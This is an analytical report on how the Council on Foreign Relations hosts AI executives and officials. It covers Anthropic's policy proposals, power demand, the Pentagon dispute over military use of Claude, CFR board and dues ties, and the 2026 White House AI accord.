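At the May 2025 panel, Jack Clark, who ran Anthropic's public policy team, said AI was already making "cyber mischief" such as phishing and low-grade hacking easier, but he did not expect a single such attack to do massive damage to national security. He considered biology more serious. Anthropic and other companies had found that models could meaningfully help experts trying to do harm, as well as the unskilled people Amodei had worried about. Clark compared biology to "a load of loaded guns lying around on a table", which had been safe mainly because few people knew how to use them. Ten days later, Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

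His description of cyber risk became outdated faster. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. A year later, the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found. Segal's description was closer to what happened. He said that past fears about hackers in basements had been overstated but that AI might make them come true, and that after two or three years it could help attackers map critical infrastructure and cause failures that spread between systems.

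Clark also said AI companies had seen less propaganda than people once feared. Segal mostly agreed, but pointed out that Anthropic's own latest report described bots that got more engagement by tailoring replies to each user.

Kat Duffy, who presided, asked each panellist for one policy they would enact if they could do so instantly. Clark said he would "massively" expand the AI Safety Institute. With more money, he said, it could test models for how well they did the work agencies needed, as well as for dangers. Agencies could then buy models that passed, without each running its own lengthy assessment. Segal also listed the institute, partly because foreign governments often didn't know which American agency to talk to about AI standards.

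The proposal would help Anthropic as well as the public. Clark complained that selling to the government was like crawling across broken glass for any company that hadn't started out as a defence contractor. A government test that also qualified companies for federal contracts would remove much of that difficulty. But it would also give the testers a reason to please the agencies waiting to buy, which is a bad incentive for a body that is supposed to find dangers.

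In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. Amodei had suggested at CFR using the institute to examine Chinese models. That September, the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found them less capable and less secure than American ones.

### Fifty gigawatts

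In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House to plan for fifty gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. Amodei told CFR that this was about as much as the whole US grid had added in 2024. Clark told the panel that a large gas plant produces two gigawatts and that Vogtle in Georgia, the country's largest nuclear plant, produces about 4.5. The industry would therefore need the equivalent of about eleven plants the size of Vogtle.

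Amodei's comparison makes the job sound easier than it is, because most of the capacity added in 2024 was solar panels and batteries, and a solar farm averages only about a quarter of its maximum output. Clark was asking for baseload power, which runs around the clock. He blamed slow permits, disputes with states over transmission lines and a failure to build on military land, and warned that China was starting several reactors a year.

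Some people at the two meetings questioned whether demand had to grow this fast. Esther Dyson told Amodei that the world was "going mad for datacenters" at the expense of everything else, and Wafa Ben-Hassine of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, asked Clark whether developers should look at lighter models. Amodei admitted that AI might worsen environmental problems before helping to solve them, while Clark talked only about building more supply.

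The companies and the Trump administration both want more energy for AI. Lewin said at CFR that energy might be "the limiting factor" for AI and that the president wanted "more and more and more" of it. The officials agreed less about what the government itself should build. Helberg said public research spending probably didn't lead to much innovation, since most American inventions came from companies. In June 2026 CFR released a recording, *On AI, Quantum, and the Future of American Science*, in which Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, discussed the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI for scientific discovery. According to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), Gil's goals included new AI supercomputers and frontier models made for science.

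### Who sets the limits on military use

Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman who has sat on the boards of both CFR and OpenAI, said that if he could make one change instantly, he would give government secure AI. Each agency would have a model as good and as up to date as the public one, but nobody outside the agency could reach it, and staff would see only what they had permission to see. He had once spent a week or more reading old files before a posting, and thought such a system could do the work in minutes. Clark said the industry could already provide most of this. He said the harder problem was that agencies kept their information in separate compartments and formats, and a model is only useful if it can reach the information.

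Anthropic soon got much of what Clark wanted. In June 2025 it announced versions of Claude for national security agencies, and in July the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. This made it much more pressing to decide how to limit such uses, a question Amodei had left open at CFR. He had said that the United States would be "defenseless" if it didn't use AI for national security, but that everyone agreed there should be limits. His example of a use that should be off limits was letting AI fire nuclear weapons without a human in the loop, which he called the plot of *Dr. Strangelove*. He said Anthropic was still working out which less extreme uses to rule out, and hoped it would be among the leaders in defining appropriate use.

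In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March.

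Amodei was probably right that nearly everyone accepts some limits. The Pentagon held that the law already supplied them and that a contractor should not add more. That position has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. But there is little law on autonomous weapons, and Hurd had told the panel that autonomy was already changing the war in Ukraine, where a $20,000 drone could destroy a $6 million radar. He also said that military AI needs much longer testing than a chatbot because it has to work the first time. That supports Anthropic's argument about reliability, but it doesn't settle whether the company or the Pentagon should judge when a model is ready.

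## Does the Council connect AI companies with the foreign-policy establishment?

CFR brings AI companies together with current and former officials, probably more through its board, corporate memberships and trips than through its public meetings. It is much harder to show that this contact changes policy. The largest companies don't depend on CFR for access to officials. In September 2026, their leaders addressed the UN Security Council and signed an agreement at the White House.

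### The board

Among AI companies, Google has the clearest tie to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google and its parent company Alphabet, is on CFR's board. James Manyika, another senior Google executive, left the board in 2025, according to CFR's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), so for a time Google executives held two of its about three dozen seats.

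Two former officials link CFR's board to OpenAI and Anthropic. Will Hurd was a CFR director when he spoke on the May 2025 panel with Jack Clark. He had left OpenAI's board in 2023 and become chief strategy officer of CHAOS Industries, a defence technology company. Christopher Liddell joined CFR's board in 2025, and Anthropic appointed him to its own board in February 2026. He had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House and, before that, Microsoft's finance chief.

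A seat on CFR's board mainly lets a director get to know the other directors, who in July 2025 included Thomas Donilon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and William McRaven, who had commanded US special operations forces. Directors can't simply dictate what CFR's fellows conclude, because the fellows publish under their own names. But directors do chair some of CFR's meetings. Deven Parekh, a director, questioned Reid Hoffman about AI, and another director, Afsaneh Beschloss, questioned the State Department's Jacob Helberg and Jeremy Lewin about foreign assistance.

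### Dues and trips

More than a hundred companies belong to CFR's corporate programme, according to CFR's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The cheapest membership costs $50,000 a year and includes a one-hour briefing from a CFR fellow and invitations to hundreds of events. A $100,000 membership includes four briefings, one of which can be with Michael Froman, and six seats at dinners with the board. CFR also offers members small gatherings meant for "candid exchange" between executives and policymakers, but no level of membership includes a speaking slot.

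The report does not list the member companies, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google pays dues. Even if all three do, CFR hardly needs their money. The corporate programme brought in $6.5 million in the year to June 2025, and one top-level membership would be about 1.5 per cent of that. A year later, one family foundation gave CFR $50 million. None of the large gifts named in the 2026 report came from an AI company.

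Nvidia and Google also hosted an AI "boot camp" in Silicon Valley for CFR's major donors. The donors presumably went to learn about the technology, but one of the companies teaching them has a financial interest in export policy. Nvidia sells the chips that export controls restrict, so it stands to gain if the government loosens the controls that Dario Amodei defended at CFR.

In December 2025 more than two hundred people attended a CFR symposium in Menlo Park, California, where Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was a keynote speaker. Participants could also visit Meta, Palantir and Salesforce. At the symposium, Porat discussed the state of AI with Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, and Peter Kyle, the business and trade secretary. This is the most direct link in the public record, since a Google executive shared a stage with two serving cabinet ministers whose decisions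 affect Google. CFR had also hosted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in the year to June 2025.

Much of the audience at the public meetings already belongs to both AI and foreign-policy circles. Cam Kerry of Brookings, who asked Amodei about training data, had been acting commerce secretary under Obama. Shaarik Zafar, who asked the Clark panel about poorer countries' access to AI, worked for Meta and had earlier been a State Department envoy. People like them already have ties to government, which CFR helps them maintain.

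### LEAD AI

In the year to June 2026, CFR launched LEAD AI, its AI policy programme, with Kat Duffy as director. The programme treats decisions about deploying AI as foreign policy, on the grounds that the systems people install today will affect security and democracy for decades. It brings together executives, engineers, officials and civil society groups. It also helps run dinners for executives in charge of adopting AI, and a monthly series for CFR's younger members on subjects such as AI threats and China's progress.

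CFR's *LEAD AI* page lists three funders: the MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Hewlett Foundation. None is an AI company, but Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages giving for other donors, so the original source of its contribution isn't clear from the listing.

The programme can share some of the industry's aims without taking its money. One of its research questions is how trustworthy use could set American AI apart from other countries' AI. The question is reasonable for an organisation concerned with American foreign policy, but it assumes that American AI should win customers abroad, which the companies also want.

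CFR's fellows may be a more important channel than its events. Some came straight from government, including Vinh Nguyen, the senior fellow for AI, who was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer. Over the year to June 2026, fellows briefed Congress on export controls and the security implications of AI, and executive branch officials also asked for briefings on AI. Fellows also brief the companies that pay corporate dues. A fellow who briefs both officials and companies can carry one side's concerns to the other, and the public would see very little of it.

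### An evening about Demis Hassabis

Sebastian Mallaby launched *The Infinity Machine*, his biography of Google DeepMind's chief executive, at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in spring 2026. David Rubenstein, CFR's chairman and a cofounder of the investment firm Carlyle, presided. Eleven people asked questions from the floor or online, according to CFR's transcript. Four worked in banking or investment, and one, Maryum Saifee, was a serving American diplomat. She asked whether writing the book had left Mallaby more hopeful or more fearful, and he said both.

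Mallaby admired Hassabis and called him the smartest person he had met while working on the book. He was convinced that Hassabis sincerely cared about safety, citing Hassabis's religious upbringing and his courtesy to a stranger who had lectured him about AI. This is weak evidence of how someone will run a company under commercial pressure. Mallaby also raised the obvious charge that Hassabis is a hypocrite for thinking AI is dangerous while continuing to make it more powerful. He answered that Hassabis would not improve matters by resigning to become a professor.

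He thought the head of a single company could do little for safety. If two labs are careful and eight are not, he said, the world is no safer, so governments have to enforce standards on all of them. He cited Amodei's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, which he considered principled, but he doubted it had made anybody safer.

Alan Raul, who teaches at Harvard Law School, asked whether Hassabis felt obliged to press governments for such standards. Mallaby said that Hassabis preferred to choose his moments and work behind the scenes. In 2023 Hassabis suggested that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hold an AI safety conference and invite China. Sunak held it that November at Bletchley Park. Mallaby said the conference produced no concrete result but started a conversation.

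Froman asked what difference it would make whether the United States or China reached superintelligence first, if both were going to get there. Mallaby didn't think it was a winner-takes-all race. Even if AI improved itself very quickly, he argued, people would still have to build the data centres and power plants, then fit the systems into law firms and other workplaces one at a time. He thought this left room for deals, and proposed letting China have more advanced chips if it stopped releasing models whose weights anyone can download, a practice he thought nobody should allow.

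Amodei had argued at CFR for the opposite policy on chips. Mallaby's bargain would reduce the United States' lead in computing and would be hard to verify, since a model's weights are only a file. It would also remove some of the cheapest competition facing companies such as Google. But it addresses a weakness in Amodei's position, because export controls only delay the arrival of dangerous models in China.

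The discussion did not fully examine the danger that gives the subject much of its urgency. Mallaby said AI could cause a catastrophe if criminals or terrorists used it, or if it turned against people. He said he had spent the first couple of years of the project assuming that a smarter system would have no reason to turn against people. Rubenstein moved on to the founding of OpenAI before Mallaby could explain what changed his mind. Jay Markowitz of Regeneron Ventures later pointed out the interruption, but then asked about AI in war, and Mallaby answered that question instead.

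### Speaking to governments directly

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow the improvement of their best models. Connor Martin, a CFR fellow who used to help run the Treasury Department's reviews of foreign investment, wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. He compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since each might be willing to slow down, but not if its rivals could take advantage.

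On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council in New York, and Amodei joined by video. Their audience included foreign ministers. Altman asked for international standards, fast reporting of AI incidents and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Both promised to slow the release of models they found threatening, though both companies had released new models in the week after their first calls for restraint. The day before, Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

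Six days later, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Amodei attended in person and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. The accord's standards are voluntary, but Trump called them "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

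The White House then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December it met executives from the companies to set deadlines for their safety work (The News International, *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*, 2026).

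At CFR in 2025, Amodei could hope that someone in the audience would repeat his arguments to an official. Eighteen months later he stood beside the US president at a press briefing, a kind of access that no CFR meeting offers. The companies still did not get everything they asked for, because Altman and Amodei wanted international rules and the president had already refused them.

### A platform for the industry?

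CFR's evenings with AI executives can be criticised for giving companies a respectful audience for policies that suit them. Clark's proposal for government testing, for example, would also have helped Anthropic win federal contracts. The companies' warnings elsewhere have drawn similar criticism. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

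In CFR's defence, it publishes many of these conversations in full, so anyone can check an executive's forecasts later. Members can ask what they like. When Froman raised the accusation of marketing, Amodei cited Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, so the public could hold him to it when the company later loosened it.

CFR's fellows have also criticised the industry and the government's dealings with it. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by CFR on 1 October 2026, Martin judged the White House accord by the standard he had worked under at the Treasury, where the law required agreements to reduce security risks to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord said the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Martin wrote that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can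 show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies used "will" only when they agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Martin thought this exception might matter. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that rival labs could cooperate on safety, and Trump's signature could be a hint that regulators would not enforce those rules against such cooperation. That reading is more plausible because Trump chose the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, to help lead the task force.

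Martin's main objection was that the accord didn't change the companies' incentives. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. He argued that a company in that position will move money from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability. The deadlines discussed in December could make the promises easier to check, but they don't change those incentives.

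Some people outside CFR shared Martin's view. Wheeler (2026) objected in Brookings' *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord let the companies decide how much oversight they would have. At CFR, Nguyen was more hopeful and argued in *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation could work if the government and others took part.

On 16 November CFR held a panel on the task force's dealings with the companies, *AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The speakers were Duffy, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Dave Lee, a Bloomberg columnist, moderated. Nobody from the task force or the six companies was on the panel. CFR released the discussion as a podcast, *On AI Safety and Governance*.

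The complaint about CFR is strongest here. Amodei spoke without an expert opponent, and the November panel discussed the AI companies with no company representative there to respond. The Clark panel came closer to a real exchange because Adam Segal could correct Clark on the spot. Critical articles are useful, but an executive can ignore them more easily than a well-informed person on the same panel.

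### Influence on policy

No government AI policy is documented as having originated in a CFR meeting. CFR doesn't claim one in its 2026 annual report, even though the report is partly a fundraising document and lists other successes. The closest example is a CFR task force on economic security, whose members briefed nearly thirty members of Congress. Several of the task force's recommendations ended up in draft bills, but they came from a long study with a published report rather than from a meeting.

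The companies did not get what they asked for at CFR. The government loosened the chip controls Amodei wanted to keep, and it refocused the AI Safety Institute that Clark wanted to expand. The administration withdrew the diffusion rule the day after Clark's panel, but it had announced its plan to do so the week before. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), a trade-press article, covered proposals by Nguyen, a CFR fellow. The coverage is evidence that people noticed the proposals, but not that the task force adopted any.

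CFR's influence could still be larger than this record suggests, since its rules let officials pass on privately what they hear at its events. This influence would also be gradual. A member who has heard several executives describe AI as a contest with China may come to see it that way without adopting any company's proposal.

Still, going straight to a government seems to work better when an AI executive has a specific request. In the clearest case of an executive's idea becoming government action, which Mallaby described at his launch, Hassabis had personally taken the idea to the prime minister.
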